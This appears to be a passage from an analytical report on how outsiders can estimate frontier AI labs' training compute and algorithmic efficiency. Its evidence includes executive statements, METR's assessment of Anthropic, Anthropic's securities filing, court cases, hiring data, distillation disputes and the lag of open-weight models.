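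Amodei's simpler factual claims are more useful. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. Six weeks earlier, Erdil had guessed that Anthropic had probably distilled it from a larger model. Many Anthropic employees would have known if Amodei's denial was false, so it deserves more weight than Erdil's guess.

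The cost also gives a rough figure for training compute. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak, a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, and $20 million to $50 million buys 1.4 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The assumptions about price and utilisation add some uncertainty, but this range is far narrower than the 96-fold range implied by Erdil's size estimate for GPT-4o.

Executives can be careless even with public numbers. In February 2025 Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, citing a 150-fold drop in price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But in November 2024 OpenAI still listed GPT-4o's output at a sixth of GPT-4's price. The 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that was 200 times cheaper than GPT-4 for input and 100 times cheaper for output. Nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed the problem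 if Altman had been describing training costs.

Elon Musk said in November 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. Few heads of closed labs give parameter counts. Musk was raising money for very large data centres at the time, and he didn't give the number of active parameters, which is needed to calculate training compute.

Anthropic's claims in 2026 concerned the speed of its research. The company asks each new model to make some training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A real training run can't speed up nearly that much. If a lab already gets 30 to 50% of its chips' peak speed, perfect software could make the same arithmetic only two to three times faster. The test must start from much less efficient code, so it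 measures the model's engineering skill and is weak evidence of Anthropic's training costs.

Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before. The company conceded in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

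### Assessors inside the company

A lab can make its claims more credible by letting an outsider examine the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spoke to about 15 employees and saw staff survey answers, figures on headcount and training compute, and internal test results, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

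If that is right, Anthropic's efficiency gains have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Suppose a lab's training compute and efficiency each used to grow fourfold a year, so effective compute grew 16-fold. Suppose also that each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of capability. To double the pace of capability gains, effective compute would have to grow 16^2, or 256-fold, a year. If training compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency has to grow 64-fold.

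These starting rates are invented, and METR's estimate is too uncertain to support the result. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4× when METR included other labs' models. In the example, 1.1× implies an efficiency gain of about 5× a year, 1.4× implies 12× and 2.9× implies nearly 800×. Better post-training aimed at well-defined tasks could also raise the benchmark scores without improving the models as much at everything else.

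METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't examine it. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic thereby indirectly admitted that it has methods or results it believes its rivals lack. METR could state where the redactions affected its conclusions, and it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

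METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements, because its staff read an unredacted version of the August report for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. Anthropic's public sentence was accurate but misleading, since "less than 2" could as easily mean 1.3.

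There is also a dispute about the cause. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the true share is under half, because a lab whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

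If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the lab keeps its research compute fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If the lab doubles both, progress doubles, with 45% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) coming from compute. This doesn't conflict with METR's finding about training compute, which covers the runs that produce models and not the many smaller experiments behind them. A limit on research compute would slow a lab more if Tadepalli is right, which matters for regulation. The exponents are assumptions, although Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on this equation.

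### Trade secrets in court

A company that sues over a trade secret has to show that it owned valuable information and took reasonable steps to protect it. Describing the secret fully in a public complaint would destroy it, so the company files the details under seal. In the public version, it usually names the kind of information and emphasizes its value. A complaint is also one side's argument, and only some of the later material, such as declarations and testimony, is sworn.

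In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI claimed that the technology in the files was superior to ChatGPT's, but it had an incentive to say so because it needed to show that the files were valuable. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI staff to obtain source code and knowledge of how xAI built data centres so quickly, which xAI called its "secret sauce". OpenAI denied the allegations and described the suit as harassment by Musk. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had not alleged enough about wrongdoing by the company, as opposed to the people it had hired, but allowed xAI to amend it.

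Even if every allegation were true, the pleadings would provide very little evidence about training efficiency, because they contain no figure for how much compute any of xAI's methods save. Building a data centre quickly gives a lab more training compute sooner, but it does not make training more efficient.

Criminal trials can establish more, because a jury must find the facts proved beyond reasonable doubt. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors showed that he had copied confidential files to a personal account while working with technology companies in China. The files concerned Google's TPU chips, its systems for running graphics processors, and software that joins thousands of chips into one machine for training. The verdict supports the view that a lab's advantage lies partly in how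 it engineers the hardware and software beneath its models, but the public record doesn't show how large that advantage is.

Copyright cases have revealed more about data than trade-secret cases have about algorithms. In June 2025, in a suit brought by authors against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and later bought and scanned large numbers of print books. If a book averages 100,000 tokens, seven million copies contain 0.7 trillion tokens, about 2% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train its larger V4 model. Many of the copies were probably duplicates. Books could still matter more than their volume suggests because they are long, edited texts, but the ruling doesn't give their share of Anthropic's training data or measure what they contributed to its models.

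### Anthropic's securities filing

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is preliminary, and the cover states that no regulator has judged its accuracy. But the company and its underwriters are liable to investors for material misstatements, so the filing's numbers deserve more trust than those in an interview or a blog post.

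Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the compute went to serving customers and most went to research and development. Spending on compute reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) compares this with $433 million in all of 2023 and puts OpenAI's growth at 3× a year.

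The filing also lets outsiders check earlier leaks. On October 21, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, discussed a leaked draft that showed first-half revenue of $16.3 billion and a loss of $80.7 billion. The public version confirmed the revenue within days. This leak was easier to trust than the one about GPT-4 because a journalist had seen the document rather than only heard a number.

Even accurate financial figures can mislead readers who don't check what they include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the huge loss came from revaluing notes as the company's share price rose, while its cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion. Anyone who read the loss as research spending would be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Epoch AI had earlier worked from press reports of a leaked projection, which put the 2025 loss at $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation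 and amortisation. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, gives an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Operating losses include depreciation and amortisation, so the projection may have been off by less than the difference between the two figures.

Future commitments are even harder to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Downing, who gives a total of about $800 billion, described the same filing but presumably counted different contracts. Parekh's total for the draft reached $750 billion only by including up to $150 billion in deals still under negotiation. These totals help show how much compute Anthropic may have in a few years, but they don't help estimate the efficiency of a model it has already trained.

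### Why spending is a loose bound

If more than half of the $8.945 billion went to research and development, the research and development budget was between about $4.5 billion and $8.9 billion. At the price and utilisation assumed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that would buy 3 × 10^27 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP. A model that Anthropic trained entirely out of this budget can't have taken more than 6 × 10^27 FLOP, unless its compute was cheaper than assumed. But the filing gives no useful lower limit on the compute used for any one model. If the largest run took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it used 5 to 10% of the budget, and an outsider who assigned the whole budget to that run would underestimate the model's efficiency 10- to 20-fold.

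Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute the year before, and that only a minority of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, failed runs and models that OpenAI never released. Some of this spending produces the methods that make the final run efficient, so a lab's low training cost may be the result of heavy spending on research compute.

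Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that labs regularly report how they allocate compute and gives a partial snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. In the week of July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6% of research compute and research driven by AI about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The share that went to the final training run of each released model would be far more useful for estimating efficiency. A single week would still be a poor guide to that share, because a training run can occupy much of a lab's hardware for three months and then none.

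Spending is also a poor measure of compute. If chips of a given performance become 30% cheaper each year, a lab whose spending grows fourfold in a year gets 5.7 times as much compute. Labs pay different prices, depending on when they signed their contracts and whose chips they use. Anthropic rents from several cloud companies and has ordered Google-designed TPUs through Broadcom, so no single hourly price applies to all its compute.

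OpenAI has published no comparable filing, and Parekh expected it to list its shares in 2027. It has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Epoch AI found that Anthropic almost certainly had far less compute than OpenAI in 2025, though its models competed with OpenAI's. Anthropic may have been more efficient, but OpenAI also had hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users to serve, and neither company has disclosed how much compute went into the models being compared.

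Other companies' documents fill some of the gaps. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that before Anthropic published its own filing, its largest known contract had become public through a competitor's S-1. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, report enough for Epoch AI to separate research compute from staff costs, which it couldn't do for Anthropic from press reports. Google files accounts every quarter, but they don't show how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI could therefore say only that DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s.

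## Hiring, missing papers and rivals' copies

A company's accounts show how much it spends on research, but not what the researchers are working on. Job advertisements, staff moves and the subjects a lab stops publishing on can give some idea of that. To judge whether a lab is still the only one with a method, outsiders can also watch how quickly rivals match its results.

### What hiring shows

In January 2025 OpenAI advertised for engineers to design sensors and mechanical parts for robots, several years after it had closed its first robotics team. The advertisements revealed the change of direction long before OpenAI had a robot to show. Specialist recruitment can also reveal what training data a lab wants. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers to write prompts and build financial models for training its systems. Author lists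 can show what a lab's staff work on. The credits in the GPT-4 report divide OpenAI's staff into teams, one of which worked only on long context, although the report doesn't describe that team's methods.

The most detailed recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies in August 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 19.2% of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months specialized in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, compared with 15.6% of those who had joined. DeepMind was gaining ground in robotics and machine learning for science.

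Zeki's language-model figures are shares of leavers and new hires, not headcounts, so they don't establish the net loss that Zeki reports. DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one who left. At that rate, it would lose about 19 language-model specialists among every 100 leavers and gain about 31 among the 200 people it hired, so it would end up with more of them.

Outsiders can infer little about the size of an efficiency gain from even a clear shift in hiring. Hiring reflects how much effort a lab is putting into a subject, but fifty engineers may find nothing while one finds a change that halves the compute for a training run. A lab may also recruit because it is behind. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, a DeepMind employee said Google had neglected agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself, while it defended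 its search business against ChatGPT. If Google then advertised for coding specialists, its job ads would look much like those of a lab that had made a breakthrough.

Zeki's figures also show DeepMind losing some of its appeal to researchers. Its ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. Its share of hires for these roles across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive.

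That is only a correlation, and there are several other explanations. Current and former employees told Nolan about large offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's position and the attraction of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Axios reports that several employees have said publicly that they resigned over Google's April 2026 deal with the Pentagon. The ratio would also fall if DeepMind hired fewer people while departures stayed the same. Google says attrition among its AI staff was lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. A better test of Zeki's suggestion would compare departures among researchers who used to publish often with departures among those who rarely did.

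### Papers that stop appearing

The best-known inference from missing papers dates from 1942. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, had helped discover two years earlier that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. He searched foreign journals in a university library for responses to the discovery. He found none, and noticed that the leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

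Flyorov was right, as American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back their papers on fission. His inference was unusually strong because fission was a small, new field, in which physicists had published roughly a hundred papers in 1939, and he knew who the main researchers were. They had no obvious reason to all lose interest at once in such an exciting subject.

Bayes' rule shows why the same inference is weaker for AI labs:

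odds of a secret after the silence = odds before × P(silence if there is a secret) ÷ P(silence if there is none)

Suppose Flyorov had thought there was a 10% chance of a secret project, a 90% chance that the papers would stop if there was one, and a 1% chance that they would stop if there wasn't. The silence would have multiplied his odds by 90 and raised his estimate to 91%. A leading AI lab in 2026 says little about its training methods whether or not it has an important secret. If the chance of silence is 95% with such a secret and 80% without one, silence raises an estimate of 10% only to about 12%.

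AI labs withhold routine methods and embarrassing results as well as valuable discoveries, and DeepMind's embargo only delays some papers. Researchers also change jobs or subjects. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold 2 paper had left DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the company had reassigned most of the paper's authors during the previous year, to Gemini and to subjects such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion. If these people now publish less about the shapes of proteins, the reason is probably their new work and not a secret discovery.

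Missing papers would be better evidence if they were confined to one subject. If a lab stopped publishing on a subject where it had led the field, but kept publishing on most others and still employed the same people, outsiders would have good reason to suspect secret work. They would still learn only the subject of that work. Flyorov could infer that a bomb project existed, but not how far it had got or how the bomb would work. Soviet spies supplied the designs and had been reporting on British bomb research since 1941, so Stalin's government didn't depend on Flyorov's inference.

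### What people take with them

Hiring also spreads methods. By Zeki's count, 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Gemini, moved to OpenAI in June. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's move, and two more AlphaFold researchers followed him. Such researchers know which expensive experiments failed as well as which succeeded, and can save a new employer a good deal of compute without taking any files.

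The law does little to stop this in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because the state's courts do not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. British courts sometimes enforce them, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind held some of its British staff to such terms for up to a year, paying them not to work. If the field's training efficiency improves threefold or tenfold a year, the two rates Ho gives, much of what a researcher remembers may be out of date by the time they can join a competitor.

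Some labs gain more from these moves than others. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Since 2022 its research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, and OpenAI's by about 97%. If both grew at those rates in 2025, departures that year equalled about 7% of Anthropic's research and engineering staff at the start of the year and about 21% of OpenAI's. Anthropic therefore probably learned more from its rivals' former employees than the rivals learned from people who left Anthropic.

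Fewer researchers seem to carry methods from American labs to Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay there. Chinese labs must therefore rely more on published work, their own experiments and what they can learn from American labs' products.

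### How quickly rivals reproduce a result

AlphaFold 2 is a good test of how much a rival can rebuild from an outline. When DeepMind presented the system at a prediction contest in late 2020, other researchers learned that it used attention to compare related protein sequences, that a separate module built the three-dimensional structure, and that the whole system was trained together. They did not learn the exact architecture, the loss function or the improvements to training. A team led by the University of Washington built its own version, RoseTTAFold, and both groups published on the same day in July 2021. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

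In seven months, academics reproduced most of AlphaFold 2's result with RoseTTAFold, but perhaps not most of its efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2, but still guesses that DeepMind's method was more efficient. The RoseTTAFold estimate assumes only about a quarter of the peak speed of the chips' matrix units, so the academics may have used more compute than DeepMind.

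Reasoning models spread faster. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts DeepSeek's R1 130 days behind the closed models at its release in January 2025, exactly the time since OpenAI's first preview of o1. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If the rumour is true, ignorance of the method explains little of the five months before Anthropic released its own reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

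Counting from a product's release makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Reuters reported on Q*, the project that led to o1, in November 2023, 14 months before R1. OpenAI kept its lead in reasoning for most of that time and lost it soon after customers could try o1. The release showed rivals that the approach worked, and OpenAI explained roughly how in its announcement. A lab might keep a new method secret for longer if it doesn't sell a model based on it.

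Rivals may also have already developed most of what they needed to build a similar model. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning procedure that it later used for R1. Outsiders can't tell how much of R1 DeepSeek would have built without OpenAI's example.

Distillation can let a rival catch up just as quickly, and the dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard distillation is to recognize. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model on July 16, 2026, and it immediately beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public comparison of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this result as the end of an American lead that officials had put at six to 12 months. A week later, British and American government testers published much weaker results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment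 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. In 41 tests of attacks on browser software, it never gained full control of its target, while the leading models did so in 20 tests on average.

Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the uneven results support the accusation. Distillation could explain them, because a student model learns best whatever its developer asked the teacher about, and closed labs block many requests for help with cyberattacks. But a company could get the same pattern without distilling if it worked hard on coding and neglected cyberattacks.

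Estimates of how long an advantage will last depend heavily on whether a rival lab has rebuilt the method or only distilled the results. A lab that has rebuilt the method can improve on it, but one that has only distilled the results will need access to the next teacher model, which the leading labs can restrict.

### The argument from Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 with a long technical report. Meta chose an ordinary dense Transformer over a mixture of experts to keep training stable, and trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens. That took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Raschka estimates that the model was 71 days behind the best closed models when it was released.

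Some observers concluded that the leading labs had no large secret algorithmic improvement, because Meta had used public, conservative methods and about the same amount of compute to train a model that was nearly as good. If OpenAI or Anthropic had a method that made training ten times as efficient, its models should have been far ahead of Meta's.

Benchmark scores put rough numbers on this argument. Meta reported 73.3% on MMLU-Pro for its own model, 74.0% for GPT-4o and 77.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mertens and colleagues' main estimate of how scores rise with compute implies that a rival with the same compute but ten times the efficiency would have scored about 86%. The actual leads correspond to efficiency gains of only 1.1-fold for GPT-4o and 1.8-fold for Sonnet.

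The argument's weak point is its assumption of equal compute. Amodei's statement about Sonnet's cost implies roughly 1.4 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less than Meta used. Allowing for that, Anthropic was about 2 to 5 times as efficient as Meta. Estimates of GPT-4o's compute based on price and speed range from 7.5 × 10^23 to 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so OpenAI could have been somewhat less efficient than Meta, up to 57 times as efficient, or anywhere in between. The argument is therefore evidence against a very large secret improvement at Anthropic, but it provides almost no evidence about OpenAI.

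It also covers only the methods behind models already on sale. OpenAI previewed o1 seven weeks after Meta released Llama 3.1. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose by 14 points per year once the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. The full version of o1 scored about 13 points more than the version of GPT-4o released a month earlier, an improvement that would have taken more than two years at the slower rate. Part of the gain came from letting the model write much longer answers, which doesn't make training more efficient. Still, OpenAI had a very valuable undisclosed method when Llama 3.1 seemed to show that no lab did.

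### Can copying make up for less compute?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether such labs could make up a tenfold difference in spending by finding better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling the leaders' models. Any of these would close the gap only if it helped the poorer labs much more than the richer ones.

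Labs with less compute have a strong reason to look for savings, and they can try risky designs because a failed run costs them less. But testing whether a method works at scale takes compute, and some methods save more in larger runs. Epoch AI points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models were developed at OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute. It therefore expects labs with more compute to find new methods at least as fast as those with less.

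Copying works in both directions, since large labs read DeepSeek's papers and hire from smaller companies. But much of the cost remains. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy finished recipes.

Distillation favours the followers. DeepSeek greatly improved smaller models by training them on about 800,000 of R1's answers, or some 4 billion tokens. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of having had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If that is right and each exchange ran to about 10,000 tokens, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make training several times as efficient across a broad range of tasks, and far more efficient than that on a narrow one.

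The benefit shrinks with the size of the student, and it shrinks unevenly:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student came close to its teacher on MATH but scored nearly a third lower than its teacher on the science questions. Followers also need to run large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because distillation alone probably can't teach a model to reason well in many different settings.

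Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. It admits that the evidence is thin, and a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could overturn the conclusion. This conclusion applies to matching the leaders' newest models, and reaching the level they had six months ago is much easier.

### How far behind the followers are

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models by Raschka's measure, which counts the days since a closed model first matched or beat the open model's score on an index of benchmarks. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon has far more hardware than Moonshot and can hire from the leading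 American labs, so having these advantages doesn't guarantee a short lag, though Amazon may not have been trying to match the best closed models.

The estimated lag depends on how researchers define the gap, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose the best closed model scores 140 in January, its successor scores 150 in July, and an open model scores 145 in October. The open model is three months behind the better closed model and nine months behind the worse one. A straight line between the two closed models reaches 145 in April, which gives a lag of six months. Raschka's method corresponds to the three-month answer, so it tends to give short lags.

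The choice of benchmarks matters as much. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found DeepSeek's larger V4 model about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, including some that aren't public. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the lag was about two months. *How far behind are open models?* also found a larger lag on private tests across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on those and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

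Epoch AI reports that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026. Under its lenient test, an open model has caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of comparisons that allow for statistical error. Requiring the open model to have the higher central score raises the lag to six months. The true lag may be longer still, because closed labs don't always release their best models.

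Estimates for cyberattack skills are similar. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
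| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, May 2026 | 8 months |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models, cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | 3 months |

Converting a lag into an efficiency gap requires an estimate of how fast the leaders are improving. If their training compute grows fourfold a year and their efficiency threefold, their effective compute grows 12-fold. A follower three months behind then has about half the leader's effective compute, since 12^(3/12) is about 1.9, and one eight months behind has about a fifth. If the follower used a tenth of the leader's training compute, it got roughly two to five times as much effective compute from each operation. The leader may still have better methods, because a follower that distils another lab's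 model benefits from the compute used to train that model.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about an eleventh of its figure for GPT-5. At Ho's two rates, ordinary progress over that time would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.7 to 3. The rest of the gap could come from distillation, from training on questions like those in the benchmarks, or from an error in the estimate of GPT-5's compute, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

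## How reliable the estimates have proved

Outsiders rarely find out whether their estimates were right, because most developers of closed models never release the true figures. A fair test also requires the estimate to have been published before the true figure. The few such cases involve xAI, DeepSeek and some old OpenAI models, and they cover estimates of size, cost or chip time, but not training efficiency. Outsiders cannot check the published estimates for GPT-5 or Claude Opus, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has released anything to compare them with.

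### The Grok models

xAI launched Grok 2 as a closed model in August 2024 and released its weights a year later. Within three days of the launch, Alan D. Thompson, the consultant whose figures Mertens and colleagues used, had published an estimate in *Grok* (2024) of about 600 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. After xAI released the weights, anyone could count the parameters. kimjohn, in *Parameter Scale of Grok-2*, a post on the download page, added up the layers and got about 270 billion, of which 115 billion are active for each token.

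Thompson's figure was therefore too high by a factor of 2.2. An estimate of training compute based on it would have been further off, because compute depends on the active parameters. At 15 trillion tokens, 600 billion parameters imply 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas 115 billion active parameters imply 1.0 × 10^25. The weights don't show how many tokens xAI used, so outsiders can't check that part of the estimate. xAI also may not have released exactly the model that Thompson assessed, since The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that Musk called the released model Grok 2.5.

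The much cruder method of assuming that Grok 2 was the same size as Grok-1 would have worked better. Grok-1 had 314 billion parameters, a quarter of them active, according to *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (Willison, 2024), so the estimate would have been only 16% too high. Someone making that assumption would still have missed that Grok 2, though smaller in total, uses about 115 billion parameters per token instead of 79 billion.

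Musk said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 are both based on a model with 3 trillion parameters, which allows a rough test of estimating size from factual recall. Li estimates 2.1 trillion for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4. These estimates are too low by factors of about 1.4 and 1.5, well within the stated margin of a factor of 3.2. They count as one success rather than two because, by Musk's account, the models share a base. Their recall scores, 76.8% and 76.6%, are consistent with that.

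It was also an easier test than Thompson's. Musk gave his figure to investors in November 2025, before Li's study appeared, and he was promoting a larger model at the time. Outsiders could check both Musk's figure and Li's estimate if xAI released Grok 3's weights. Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would do so in about six months, but Li's revised study of July 2026 still treats Grok 3 as closed.

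A third comparison rests on weaker evidence. gentic.news reports that xAI confirmed a size of 0.5 trillion parameters for Grok 4.2, presumably the model that Li lists as Grok-4.20 and estimates at 689 billion. If the report is right, Li's estimate is about 1.4 times the true size. Li's estimates would also correctly show that xAI had moved to a much smaller model, but they would put the reduction at threefold instead of sixfold.

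### DeepSeek's costs and the claim of hidden chips

DeepSeek, by contrast, published a figure that many outsiders refused to believe. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for V3's full training, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The report notes that this excludes earlier research and experiments. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

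In the SemiAnalysis newsletter article *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the $6 million headline figure wrong. They believed DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. They put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek had reported using only 2,048 H800s for V3.

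Both sets of figures could be true. The 20,000 H800s and H100s in the SemiAnalysis estimate could have done all of V3's chip-hours in about six days, so having that many chips is compatible with a cheap final run. The rest of their time could have gone to experiments, serving users and High-Flyer's trading. The newsletter was right that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out the cost of becoming able to build V3, but DeepSeek had not claimed to include it. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. Much of that spread probably comes from disagreement about which costs to count.

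The claim about the final run is easier to check. V3's active parameters and reported token count imply about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI calculated that the chips could do that much arithmetic in the reported time at only about 23% of their peak speed. Epoch AI thought that, if anything, the run looked expensive.

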